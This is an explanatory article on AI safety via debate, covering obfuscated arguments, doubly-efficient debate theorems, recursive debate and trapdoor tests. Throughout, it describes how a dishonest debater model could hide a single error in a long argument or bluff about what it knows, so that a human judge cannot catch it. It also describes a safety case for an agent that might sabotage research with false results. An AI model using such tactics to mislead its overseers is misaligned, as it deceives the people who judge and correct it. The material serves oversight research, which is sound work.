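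Another condition is that the honest debater can't convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. Perhaps the opponent wouldn't have found one, or perhaps the honest debater doesn't know whether it would have. The honest debater may also know that its opponent would have found one, but for reasons it can't put into a debate, such as a feel for the subject from solving many problems. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy for avoiding energy considerations, which are generally simpler. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a lay judge is in that position for most subjects.

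Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its view, but so do many honest arguments. An expert often reaches an answer through intuitions and shortcuts, which she has to replace in a debate with steps a layperson can follow.

Honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, can be long and depend on every step being right. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, each tree had around 30 claims before they had expanded half of it. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was over a claim to which the honest debater would give a probability of about 100% and the dishonest debater 96%. To side with the honest debater on such a claim, a judge often needs to be at least 99% confident, which they thought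 was probably asking too much. Yet differences this small matter, because if 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%.

### The RSA-2048 debate

The argument that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it fits the definition. Alice chooses X so that both debaters consider the two steps about equally likely to be the false one. Bob's reply, which rests on a primality test, also has two steps:

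1. A certain lemma is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

Each debater then claims to know that the other's argument contains a mistake, but not where.

If the debaters keep splitting both arguments into smaller steps, each argument ends in a small statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. This statement is always true in Bob's argument and almost always true in Alice's, where it is false only if the splits happen to have led to a factor. If Bob has to guess at each of about 1,024 splits, his chance of reaching a factor is around 1 in 10^308.

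Barnes and Christiano considered this example too easy. If the judge accepts that checking Bob's proof is far easier than factoring RSA-2048, Alice's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it contains none, while Bob's failure to find a factor is no evidence that there isn't one. A judge could also learn to disallow arguments like Alice's. Barnes and Christiano expected practical cases to be harder to tell apart, and pointed out that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

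### One wrong step in a thousand

A judge learns little from checking one random step of a long argument. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random will find the error in 0.1% of debates. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help if Bob has to guess which half contains the error. Narrowing 1,000 steps to one takes about ten rounds, and the probability of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

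If each debate checks one step, chosen independently at random, the probability that n debates all miss the error is 0.999^n, so it takes about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A judge who stays with one argument and never repeats a check needs only 950 checks for the same chance, but that means reading almost the whole argument, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Now suppose that the argument is Bob's, that all 1,000 steps are correct, and that Alice says one of them is wrong. The judge checks a random step and finds it correct. This was certain with Bob's argument but also 99.9% likely with Alice's, so the judge has learned almost nothing. A judge who starts out thinking it 50% likely that the argument contains one error should still think it 47% likely after checking 100 different steps without finding it, and 33% likely after 500. The probability drops to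 5% only after about 950.

This assumes the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge misjudges 1% of steps, a single check will seem to find an error in 1.0% of sound arguments and 1.1% of flawed ones.

The rules also have to determine who wins when nobody has shown an error. Under the 2019 rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw, so Alice's false argument would win 999 times out of 1,000. If the opponent only had to claim that there was a flaw somewhere, Alice could defeat every long, sound argument by making that claim. Declaring a draw doesn't solve the problem. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because a method that always ends in draws is unusable.

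### Why polynomial-time debaters support only conclusions in MA

Obfuscated arguments led Barnes and Christiano to scale back the claimed reach of debate between polynomial-time debaters to MA. Arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full are safe, because a checker, such as a model trained to imitate a human judge, can go through every step and find any error without anyone knowing in advance where it is. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's report suggested a similar method, in which each debater first writes a detailed argument and the other then quotes passages that contradict each other or lack support. The reply was that this works, but only up to MA, because a polynomial-time debater can only write an argument of polynomial length.

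The original hope was that debate could check arguments too large to write out by following just one path through them. That path is good evidence about the whole argument only if the opponent can steer the debate toward an error when there is one. In an obfuscated argument, the opponent can't locate the error, so the path is little better than a random one.

Barnes and Christiano make an exception for arguments whose conclusions fail only if many steps are wrong. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps must be wrong for the conclusion to be false, then when it is false, checking 29 steps at random gives a 95% chance of finding an error.

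They present the restriction to MA as an analogy from complexity theory and say that their *current* mechanism cannot tell the two kinds of argument apart, so a better mechanism might be able to. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) is one of the later attempts to treat the problem in a formal model.

Debate would still be useful if it were confined to MA, because an argument can be far too long for any person to read and still be small compared with the computation used to train a model. But Barnes and Christiano feared losing knowledge that doesn't come in the form of a written argument. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are much less often able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports this confidence and that a layperson can verify step by step.

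Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. In principle, the model could defend the rule in a debate by stating how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and the opponent could challenge whichever figure is wrong. But a model that learns efficiently doesn't keep a record of how the rule did on each example, so neither debater could say which half to look at, even if both were right to trust the rule.

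### Barnes's two hopes

In June 2025 Barnes discussed the problem again in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about a new protocol intended to deal with it. She did not think the protocol had solved the problem, and she described two broad classes of hope.

The first possibility is that obfuscated arguments rarely come up in practice, perhaps because they are difficult to construct for arbitrary claims. Barnes thought it plausible that the general recipe she sketched in 2020 would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

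Another possible reason is that there is usually a compact and stable honest argument for what debaters know, where stable means that small errors in the individual claims don't overturn the conclusion. The honest debater could then win with that argument. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, and mentioned one of Christiano's, unsupervised translation. A model that has learned to translate from separate bodies of text in two languages, without any sample translations, may have no compact argument that a particular translation is right. But such cases might be relatively rare. She also allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

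Later experiments have not settled this. Irving agreed with Barnes in the same discussion and added that follow-up studies of debate and related methods had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes thought researchers should use well-trained judges who engage deeply with the material, and should test whether debate gets the correct answer very reliably. Studies that look for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need many debates, so each debate has to be cheap and shallow, which leaves little room for a long argument with a hidden error.

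The second hope is for a protocol that can detect whether an argument follows the structure of the debaters' own understanding, so that if a branch contained a flaw, they could easily tell which one. Barnes sees this as the difference, apart from size, between the two arguments about RSA-2048. The debaters can use mathematical concepts to judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they have no comparable way to judge on which side of X a factor lies. With such a protocol, a judge could trust some honest arguments that are both large and fragile. It would not reach all of a model's knowledge, since there may be no human-understandable argument for some of it.

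If the first hope holds, the existing rules might be good enough for most questions that matter. If the second holds, researchers need a new protocol, and the judge needs some way to learn what the debaters could have found. A debater's word isn't enough, because Alice can always claim that she couldn't have found a flaw in Bob's argument.

### A condition in a safety case

The problem now appears in plans for arguing that an AI system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. One of the sketch's key assumptions is "no obfuscated arguments". Others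 include good human input and some assurance that the debaters don't avoid strategies that would earn them high rewards in training.

Buhl and colleagues use the assumption to support their hope that debate would reach the same conclusions as a computation far too large to run. That computation would produce every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge decide every branch, and they hope it would mostly reach true conclusions. If an argument is obfuscated, the full computation would visit the branch with the error but the debate would probably miss it, so the two could reach different conclusions.

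UK AISI published a version of the outline as a post, with a one-line summary that lists a "solution to obfuscated arguments" among the things debate needs in order to reward the right behaviour. The outline relies on prover-estimator debate for this solution, but expresses doubt that anyone could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. It leaves experiments to test whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted, among other questions, and notes that most earlier experiments used simple protocols that broke a question down only a few levels.

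## When can a debater with limited computation always find the error?

Bob can always find the error if Alice has to write out every step of a computation that he can run himself. He runs it, compares his record with hers and points to the first difference. In an obfuscated argument, he has nothing to compare, because Alice asserts the result of a computation that neither of them could carry out, for example that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.

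Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a theory on this observation in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. In the basic version, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than answering the question takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

### What the definition requires

The question is a string x of n bits with a yes-or-no answer. Everyone in the debate knows a program M that would answer it in T steps, some of which may query the human-judgement oracle with up to l bits. For a language model, M can be instructions in ordinary English, such as "leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw", and the oracle decides whether a given flaw is clear.

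Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". A debate protocol consists of an honest strategy for each of them and a procedure for the judge. Completeness and soundness must hold even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debater's time is polynomial in n, the judge's time grows at most in proportion to n and l, and the number of questions the judge puts to real people grows more slowly than n, or ideally not at all.

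The 2018 theorem guarantees that a winning reply exists. This definition requires a fixed program that produces the winning reply within a stated time for every question of the given kind. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. The definition answers the half of that objection about equal ability, because it doesn't require the two sides to be equally strong.

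### Write everything down, then point

The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes the transcript of M running on x, with the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that this step depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

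Suppose M adds up 14, 27, 9, 31 and 18. The true running totals are 14, 41, 50, 81 and 99. Alice claims that the sum is 109 and writes 14, 41, 60, 91, 109. Bob does the addition himself, sees that the records first differ at the third entry, and names that entry. The judge checks whether 41 + 9 is 60, and Alice loses. The fourth entry also differs from Bob's, but he would lose by naming it, because 60 + 31 is 91.

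The same reasoning works for any M. If Alice's final answer is wrong, some entry must be the first to differ from the true transcript. All her earlier entries are correct, so M applied to them gives the true value, and she wrote something else. Bob finds this entry with a single run of M. Unlimited computation doesn't help Alice, because no amount of it can make a wrong step correct. If her answer is correct, she writes the true transcript, so any entry Bob points to is correct.

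Each debater needs time proportional to T log T, because tracking a position in the computation takes about log T bits. For a million steps, Bob's pointer is 20 bits long. The judge needs time proportional to l log T, most of it to read the few entries that matter.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify the three-step protocol as a debate with cross-examination. The term covers questioning separate copies of a debater, as in the rules of Barnes and colleagues. For a language model, a copy can be the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. The term also covers letting the judge read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it, which is the only permission the protocol uses.

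### Narrowing a million steps to one

Without cross-examination, the judge has to read everything the debaters write, so a full transcript would be too long. Alice and Bob can instead narrow the dispute by halving. This version uses configurations, which are complete states of the machine at one moment, including its memory.

Alice claims that a computation of 1,048,576 (2^20) steps ends in "yes", and Bob knows that it ends in "no". Alice states the configuration after 524,288 steps, and Bob runs M that far. If her configuration matches his, the error lies in the second half. Otherwise, it lies in the first. The half he picks starts with a correct configuration and ends with a wrong one. Alice then states the middle configuration of that half, and the two repeat the process. After 20 rounds, one step is left, with a correct configuration before it and a wrong one after it, and the judge checks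 that step.

Bob computes 524,288 + 262,144 + … + 1 steps over all the rounds, just under one full run of M. He never has to guess, because each half is a run of a known program from a known starting point. Bob also had to know which half was wrong when Irving and colleagues used halving to count primes, but there he needed a number of steps exponential in the length of the numbers.

The judge's reading time is now proportional to S log T, where S is the size of a configuration. If the machine's memory holds 1,000 bits, the judge reads about 20,000 bits. If it holds a gigabyte, the judge reads about 20 gigabytes, and the version with the full transcript takes the judge much less work.

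Computer scientists had worked out this kind of narrowing for a different purpose. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a customer with a weak computer who rents computing power from a provider they don't trust. The customer gives the same job to several servers and referees between them if their answers differ. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a fuller account, describes a protocol that guarantees the customer the correct answer for any efficiently computable function, as long as at least one server is honest. The number of rounds is logarithmic in the length of the computation. The paper also describes a prototype, Quin, which handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

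The protocol relies on collision-resistant hashing, which lets a server commit to a large machine state by sending a short hash of it. The customer therefore does not have to read gigabytes of data, but the guarantee now depends on it being infeasible to find two different states with the same hash. A dishonest server that could find two such states could pass off one as the other.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak verifier with competing provers back to work by Feige and others in the 1980s and 1990s. It describes refereed delegation as simpler and much more efficient than protocols for a single untrusted server. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the best known method for one prover takes time proportional to S², up to logarithmic factors, while the halving debate takes S log T.

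A second debater matters more when the computation depends on human judgement. The powerful theorems about single provers work by manipulating the exact definition of the computation, and nobody has an exact definition of what people find clear, fair or harmless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main single-prover theorems are false once the computation can consult a black box. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem because the judge only has to know the black box's output at one step.

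### What the people in the loop have to do

Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so when a model drafts a long contract, somebody has to check every passage. During training with the three-step protocol, a lawyer would look only at the passage the debaters dispute. After training, the two models still debate, but without a person, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. The theorem guarantees that an efficient honest strategy exists for Bob, but not that training will find it.

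It also assumes that both debaters can predict human answers perfectly. Suppose Alice is honest and her transcript contains 10,000 predictions of what a person would say, each correct with probability 99.99%. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that she gets at least one wrong. A dishonest Bob who predicts human answers better than she does can point to that error and win, even if it doesn't affect her conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption may overestimate the models' abilities. They leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough, and what happens when the human judgements are wrong on some questions.

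### Debating when people disagree

People disagree about whether a flaw in a study is clear, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a random oracle, where the judge asks a randomly chosen person. Each question then has a probability of "yes" instead of a fixed answer. The three-step protocol fails in this setting because two honest runs of the same program can produce different transcripts, so a difference between Alice's record and Bob's no longer proves that one of them was dishonest.

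Their solution is to have the debaters generate one transcript together. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability p that the result is "yes", given the transcript so far.
2. Each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part.
3. If the result is at most p, the entry is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that p is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people. If the share who say "yes" is too far from p, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice wins.

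If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict. Suppose p is 0.75 and the numbers are 0.83 and 0.41. Their sum is 1.24, and its fractional part, 0.24, is less than p, so the entry is "yes". As long as one debater picks its number uniformly at random and the other can't see it, the fractional part is uniformly random too, and neither debater can steer the transcript. Cross-examination keeps the numbers hidden because the debaters get them from separate copies that can't communicate.

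Alice can still cheat a little at every step. If people say "yes" 75.0% of the time and she says 75.1%, no reasonable survey will catch her, but a million such shifts might change the outcome. The theorem therefore covers only programs that tolerate small shifts. A program M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K · D

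where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of "yes" on any single question. A small K means that small errors in the individual judgements have little effect on the conclusion.

To see how much K can vary, suppose M asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question and each recorded answer has a 0.1% chance of being flipped. If M computes the share who said "yes", the expected error is at most 0.1 percentage points. If M instead computes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, the result is wrong 43% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that questions like the second are hardly meaningful, because nobody could measure the answers accurately enough to settle them.

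For a K-Lipschitz program, if the honest side follows its strategy, a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 and a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates raises the reliability to 99%. The judge asks people a number of questions proportional to K². Every program of T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T, so the theorem always applies, but it saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

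### How large is "constant"?

If K is fixed, the number of human answers doesn't depend on T, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it constant. Their protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and if Bob stops the debate, the judge collects 192·d²·ln 100 answers to the disputed question. They don't calculate this number for particular values of K, but for K = 1, d is 150 and the judge needs about 19.9 million answers. For K = 10, the judge needs about two billion.

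The judge could also run M once without debaters and have a person answer every oracle question. That takes at most T answers and gives the right result with probability above two thirds, by the definition of M. With these constants and K = 1, a debate that Bob stops therefore saves human effort only if M needs more than about 20 million answers. If he doesn't stop the debate, it needs no human answers.

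The judge needs so many answers because the tolerance is very small. One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice says that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in a particular study, and Bob stops the debate. With K = 1, the judge decides for Alice only if the surveyed share is within 1/600 of her figure, or between about 74.8% and 75.2%.

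The proof isn't optimized for small constants. It uses a general-purpose probability bound, whereas the standard sample-size formula gives about two million answers for the same precision. Reworking the proof's arithmetic with d set to 10 instead of 150 still leaves the honest side ahead, and the paper's formula then gives about 88,000 answers. But the margin over one half becomes much smaller, so a reliable verdict takes many more debates. The theorem establishes how the number of human answers grows, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how many are needed.

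Alice's computation also has large constants. Her honest strategy estimates p at each step from 192·d²·ln(100T) simulated human answers, which is about 80 million when K = 1 and T is a million. A model that can output the probability directly wouldn't need these samples.

A computer-checked proof in the proof assistant Lean shows that the noisy version is correct. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* explains that the proof counts only oracle queries as time and doesn't cover memory use. The proof also takes its random numbers from outside the debate, so it doesn't check the coin-flipping between the debaters. Its constants differ from those in the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal version. Irving (2023) announced the proof in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, where he called the theorem fairly simple and the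 paper "just a baby step".

### When Alice needs a witness

So far M has computed the answer by itself. For many questions no feasible program can do that, but a feasible program can check a proposed solution. For these questions, Alice starts the protocol by stating a proposed solution w, called a witness, and the two sides then debate whether M accepts w.

If the claim is false, M rejects every w. Bob runs M on the w Alice supplies and finds the wrong step in her transcript as before, so he never needs a witness of his own. If the claim is true, Alice wins as long as she has a valid w. The theorem's time limit applies to an honest debater who receives the witness as part of the input, so it doesn't include the time needed to find one.

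The table lists the costs of the four versions, leaving out constant factors.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving (Theorem 5.1) | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full transcript, with cross-examination (Theorem 5.3) | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Noisy human judgement, with cross-examination (Theorem 6.2) | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |
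| Full transcript with a witness (Theorem 7.1) | T, if the debater has the witness | l log T | constant |

The proof of Theorem 7.1 reuses the full-transcript protocol, so the first cost in the last row should probably also be T log T. Another theorem combines witnesses with noisy judgement, at the same cost as Theorem 6.2.

In the caffeine example, the witness can be a research plan and a step-by-step justification for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider problems of this type the most important for safety, because they cover the case where a model produces a plan and an argument that it will work.

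### Who has to search?

In the witness version, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. Consider the claim that a program has no bug, meaning that no input makes it delete the user's files. The program takes a 32-byte input, computes its SHA-256 value, and deletes the files if that value equals a string h that appears in the code. Otherwise it does nothing harmful.

The programmer may have chosen a secret input and put its hash, h, into the code. The claim is then false, and the secret input is a short refutation that the judge can check by computing one hash. Or the programmer may have typed h at random. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, there is then about a 37% chance that no 32-byte input hashes to h, which would make the claim true. Someone who sees only the code can't tell these cases apart.

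One possible rule requires Bob to produce the harmful input. Alice then has nothing to do, and Bob has to search through up to 2^256 inputs. He fails, so Alice wins whether or not a secret input exists.

Under the opposite rule, Alice must prove in full that no input is harmful. If there is a secret input, no valid proof exists, so whatever she writes contains a wrong step. Bob checks her proof line by line and finds that step without learning anything about the secret input. This is enough for him to win, because the rule requires him to refute only her argument. But if no input matches h, Alice is right and still loses, because the only known way to prove it is to hash all 2^256 inputs.

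| | Bob must produce the bug | Alice must prove there is none |
|---|---|---|
| A secret input exists (the claim is false) | Alice wins, wrongly | Bob wins, correctly |
| No harmful input exists (the claim is true) | Alice wins, correctly | Bob wins, wrongly |

Changing the rule moves the search from Bob to Alice and changes which mistake the judge makes. When the decision is whether to run a program on an important computer, rejecting a safe program is usually better than accepting an unsafe one.

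The judge must then take a rejection to mean only that Alice has not established her claim, not that the program has a bug. One could hold a second debate in which Bob has to produce a bug. Together, the two debates have three possible outcomes: proved, refuted and undecided. The program with the hash would come out undecided if neither side knew a secret input. So would Barnes and Christiano's question of whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X, because neither side can find the full factorisation, which would settle the question either way.

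Neither rule matters if the debaters have enough computation to try every input. A program that takes a 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and trying them all takes around four seconds at a billion runs per second. M can then be the program that tries them all, and the version without a witness guarantees the right verdict. With a 64-bit input, trying them all at the same speed takes about 585 years.

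### Which true claims are lost

When Alice carries the burden of proof, she loses every true claim that she can't prove under the judge's rules. Some of these claims have no short proof. For example, if the rules accept only Resolution proofs, Alice can't efficiently prove that a formula is unsatisfiable when all its Resolution refutations are extremely long. A stronger proof system may help with those formulas, but most complexity theorists believe that every proof system has some unsatisfiable formulas with no short proof.

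In other cases a short proof exists but Alice can't find it. Atserias and Müller's theorem about Resolution applies to her just as it applied earlier to a debater looking for a refutation. By Bellare and Goldwasser's result, she may even know that the claim is true and still be unable to find the proof.

Alice also can't use the kind of knowledge Barnes and Christiano worried about, which doesn't come as a written argument, such as the confidence people gain when a program runs for ten years without a failure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this as a central limitation, because the models must be able to produce reasoning that people could have verified by careful analysis, however long that took. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* acknowledges that if a model reached its answer by a shortcut, an argument that people can check may be far too long to write.

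How much these losses matter depends partly on whether Alice can choose what she has to defend. If somebody gives her the program with the hash, she may be unable to defend it even if it is harmless. If she writes the program herself, she can leave out the branch that deletes files, which makes it trivial to prove that no input triggers the deletion.

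## What if the argument is too long to write out in full?

The full-transcript protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues works only if Alice can write out the whole transcript. The transcript has T steps that people could check one at a time, and a trained model may reach its answer in far fewer steps. If the model has written a large change to a program, it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement "a significant sacrifice" in their later paper on prover-estimator debate.

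*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the 2024 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, uses the extended Church-Turing thesis to argue that whatever a model does can be turned into steps a human can check. The thesis is that a simple idealised computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever the model does are both computations, so the human-checkable version should be at most polynomially longer. That can still be far too long to write out. If the length grows as the cube of the number of steps, a million steps become 10^18, and with an exponent of 100, which Brown-Cohen and Irving mention, ten steps become 10^100. They also imagine a model that can apply what it learned very quickly, but whose full justification is about as long as its training data.

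Alice could always write out the network's arithmetic, since a person can check any single multiplication. But this would only prove that the network outputs "yes", not that "yes" is the right answer.

### A second oracle for the debaters' shortcuts

Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle, D, to the model to stand for the debaters' learned heuristics. The human-judgement oracle, H, still stands for what people can judge directly. Either oracle may respond to a question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, plus some that H can't.

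Suppose the question is whether a function in a program returns the right value for a certain input. D might answer immediately, while a person would not know from the question alone but could check a trace of the function line by line. The model assumes that such an expansion always exists, meaning that for any question, a program that consults only H can reproduce D's answer. A function c of the question's length gives the number of steps this takes. Without this assumption, D's answers might have no connection to anything people can judge, and no protocol could make much use of them.

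### Expanding one step instead of all of them

Suppose that Alice's argument has 10,000 steps, each of which asks D something, and that each of D's answers expands into 10,000 steps that people can check. The full transcript would have 100 million steps. A recursive debate, in which the debaters expand only the part in dispute, looks much cheaper:

1. Alice writes her 10,000 steps, including D's answers.
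2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes the 10,000-step expansion of that step.
4. Bob names one step of the expansion.
5. The judge checks it, putting at most one question to a person.

Alice has written 20,000 steps, one five-thousandth of the full transcript. The reduction is greater with more levels, which use a chain of ever weaker oracles ending at H. With five levels of 10,000 steps each, Alice writes 50,000 steps instead of 10^20.

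Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how such a debate might go over a change to a program. Bob says that one function returns a wrong value on a particular input, and Alice traces the function to show that it doesn't. Bob then disputes a single step of the trace, a call to a library function. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

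If D knows the answer to every question in Alice's argument, the protocol works for the same reason the full transcript does, because Bob can compare Alice's record with his own at both levels.

### Bluffing about what the heuristics know

Now suppose that D answers "I don't know" to all 10,000 questions, and Alice writes "no" for each one anyway. Exactly one of her answers is wrong, and together they support a false conclusion. Bob gets the same response from D, so he can only guess which step to dispute. To have a 95% chance of finding the error, he would need Alice to expand 9,500 of her steps. That would take 95 million steps, which eliminates the saving.

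The post's definitions are a little loose. They require the expansion to reproduce D's response to every question, which taken literally includes "I don't know". Bob could then win by disputing any of Alice's answers, because the correct expansion would end in "I don't know" instead of "no". The protocol fails as described only if the expansion settles questions that D can't. This is the natural reading, since a long enough series of divisions does settle whether a number has a factor in some interval, even if no heuristic can.

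Alice can produce such an argument with little computation by using more intervals in Barnes and Christiano's factoring example. If x is the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, she divides the 1,024-bit numbers into 10,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. At most two of these claims are false. Bob picks an interval, and Alice divides it into 10,000 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After 77 rounds, each interval is a single number. Alice has written 770,000 claims without knowing whether any particular one is true, while the full tree has around 10^308 end points.

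Whether Bob can check every step depends on the number of levels. With two levels, he could check all 100 million steps, which isn't much work for a computer, but with 77 levels there are too many to check.

In general, a tree with q subclaims under each claim and d levels has q^d end points. A theorem by Li and colleagues implies that when every subclaim has to be true for the conclusion to hold, no choice of questions does much better than checking every end point. The theorem treats human judgement as a black box and assumes that the questions at the end points are all different. Even if Bob and the judge can see the whole tree, work together and talk to Alice as much as they like, they need at least 0.8 · q^d questions about human judgement to reach the right verdict at least 90% of the time. In the two-level example, that is 80 million questions. Bob can answer most of them by predicting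 what people would say, so the bound is mainly on how much computation he needs.

The proof compares a case where Alice's claim is true with one where it is false, and she behaves identically in both. Rejecting her when the claim is true counts as a mistake. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a protocol that rejects Alice for asserting things she doesn't know, whether or not they are true. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob could overcome their bound by exploiting Alice's computational limits.

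### Testing Alice on a question with a planted answer

Brown-Cohen and Irving explored an idea like this in 2024. Bob can't show which of Alice's answers is wrong, but he may be able to show that she can't answer such questions. He makes up a related question in a way that gives him the answer, which they call a trapdoor. He puts the question to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy answers correctly, Bob has to pick a step from Alice's original argument, as before. If it doesn't, he may continue the debate on his own question, where he knows how to find the error.

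This looks promising for factoring. Bob multiplies two random 1,024-bit primes to get a new number, y, and asks the copy whether y has a factor in an interval that contains his first prime. The copy can't factor y, just as Alice can't factor x. If it says "no", as Alice did 10,000 times, Bob follows the smaller and smaller intervals down to his prime, and the judge checks it with one division.

Brown-Cohen and Irving need two things for this to work in general:

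- Bob can efficiently generate questions that D can't answer, together with extra information that lets him answer them.
- Alice can't distinguish these questions from the ones that come up in real debates.

If Bob always used primes of 1,000 bits, for example, the copy could recognise his questions by the size of y. It could truthfully answer "I don't know" to those and keep bluffing about everything else.

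### Why one hash problem has a trapdoor and another doesn't

Let h be a hash function that turns two 256-bit strings into one. A standard proof-of-work puzzle, similar to the ones Bitcoin miners solve, gives a string x and asks for a string w such that h(x, w) equals a fixed value, such as 256 zeros. Checking a solution takes one hash, but Bob can't create a puzzle whose solution he already knows. If he chooses x or w first, he has to search for the other, just as Alice would. Finding even one such pair is infeasible if h is a good hash function. So Alice could bluff about puzzles like this, and Bob would have no test to give her.

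To solve this, the puzzle can instead give both x and a target y, and ask for a w such that h(x, w) = y. Bob picks x and w at random and sets y = h(x, w), which takes one hash computation. Nobody who sees only x and y can feasibly tell them from two random strings, so the question looks just like a genuine one. Alice still cannot feasibly solve the puzzle.

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the difference is that Bob can choose the target after choosing the solution. He can do the same with logical formulas of the kind used in satisfiability problems. For example, he can first decide that the variables a, b and c are all true, and then write only clauses that this choice satisfies. There are eight ways to place the negations in a clause containing all three variables, and he has to avoid only (not-a or not-b or not-c).

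But Alice can sometimes detect this simple version. Of the seven patterns Bob may use, four contain a and three contain not-a, so if he picks among them at random, a will appear without a negation in about 57% of its clauses. In a formula with thousands of clauses about a, Alice could notice this imbalance and even work out that a is true. Bob would have to plant his solution more carefully for his formulas to look like ordinary ones.

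It's unclear how Bob could do that for an arbitrary problem. If a program M checks solutions by computing M(x, w) and comparing the result with y, Bob can always choose x and w and compute y. But he doesn't know how to choose x and w so that the resulting pairs of x and y resemble the questions in real debates.

Brown-Cohen and Irving consider an assumption that would guarantee this for yes-or-no questions of the form "Does M accept any w for this x?". Under the assumption, the same question about the opposite program, which accepts whatever M rejects, comes up nearly as often as the question about M. Bob can then pick any w, which solves the original question if M accepts it and the opposite question if M rejects it. The assumption keeps his questions close enough to the real distribution that he can correct for the difference by discarding some of them.

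They reject the assumption as unreasonable. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can quickly decide whether a network contains a route from s to t of length at most k that visits no point twice. The opposite program accepts routes *longer* than k, and deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard. Debaters who could answer every shortest-path question would then also have to answer longest-path questions, which bounded debaters can't be expected to solve.

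### What the repair still lacks

A reader of the post asked why the copy couldn't answer "I don't know". This objection is serious because an honest Alice could give the same answer. She might know the factors of x, perhaps because she chose them, and her answers about x would then all be correct. A fresh copy given a different number would not know its factors and would fail Bob's test.

The reply was that one must link the two questions by showing that they are about equally difficult. If the copy keeps answering "I don't know" to problems that really are similar, that would be evidence that Alice doesn't know the answers in her argument either. But Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to state such a similarity assumption in a plausibly useful way, and they had no proof that the protocol works. They hoped that the distribution of problems in a model's training data might provide usable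 structure, and they asked for better counterexamples and cleaner definitions.

The discussion under the post also covers how often anyone would need this repair. One commenter pointed out that Alice has to spread the possible error over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may often be hard. The reply was that such cases differ from a weaker kind of obfuscation, which is probably common. If Alice has to find the best design for something, she can present the best one she found in an hour, knowing that a longer search would probably find a better one. Bob can often beat her by working for two hours. One could therefore run the debate twice, giving Alice more time in one run and Bob more time in the other, and see whether the answer changes.

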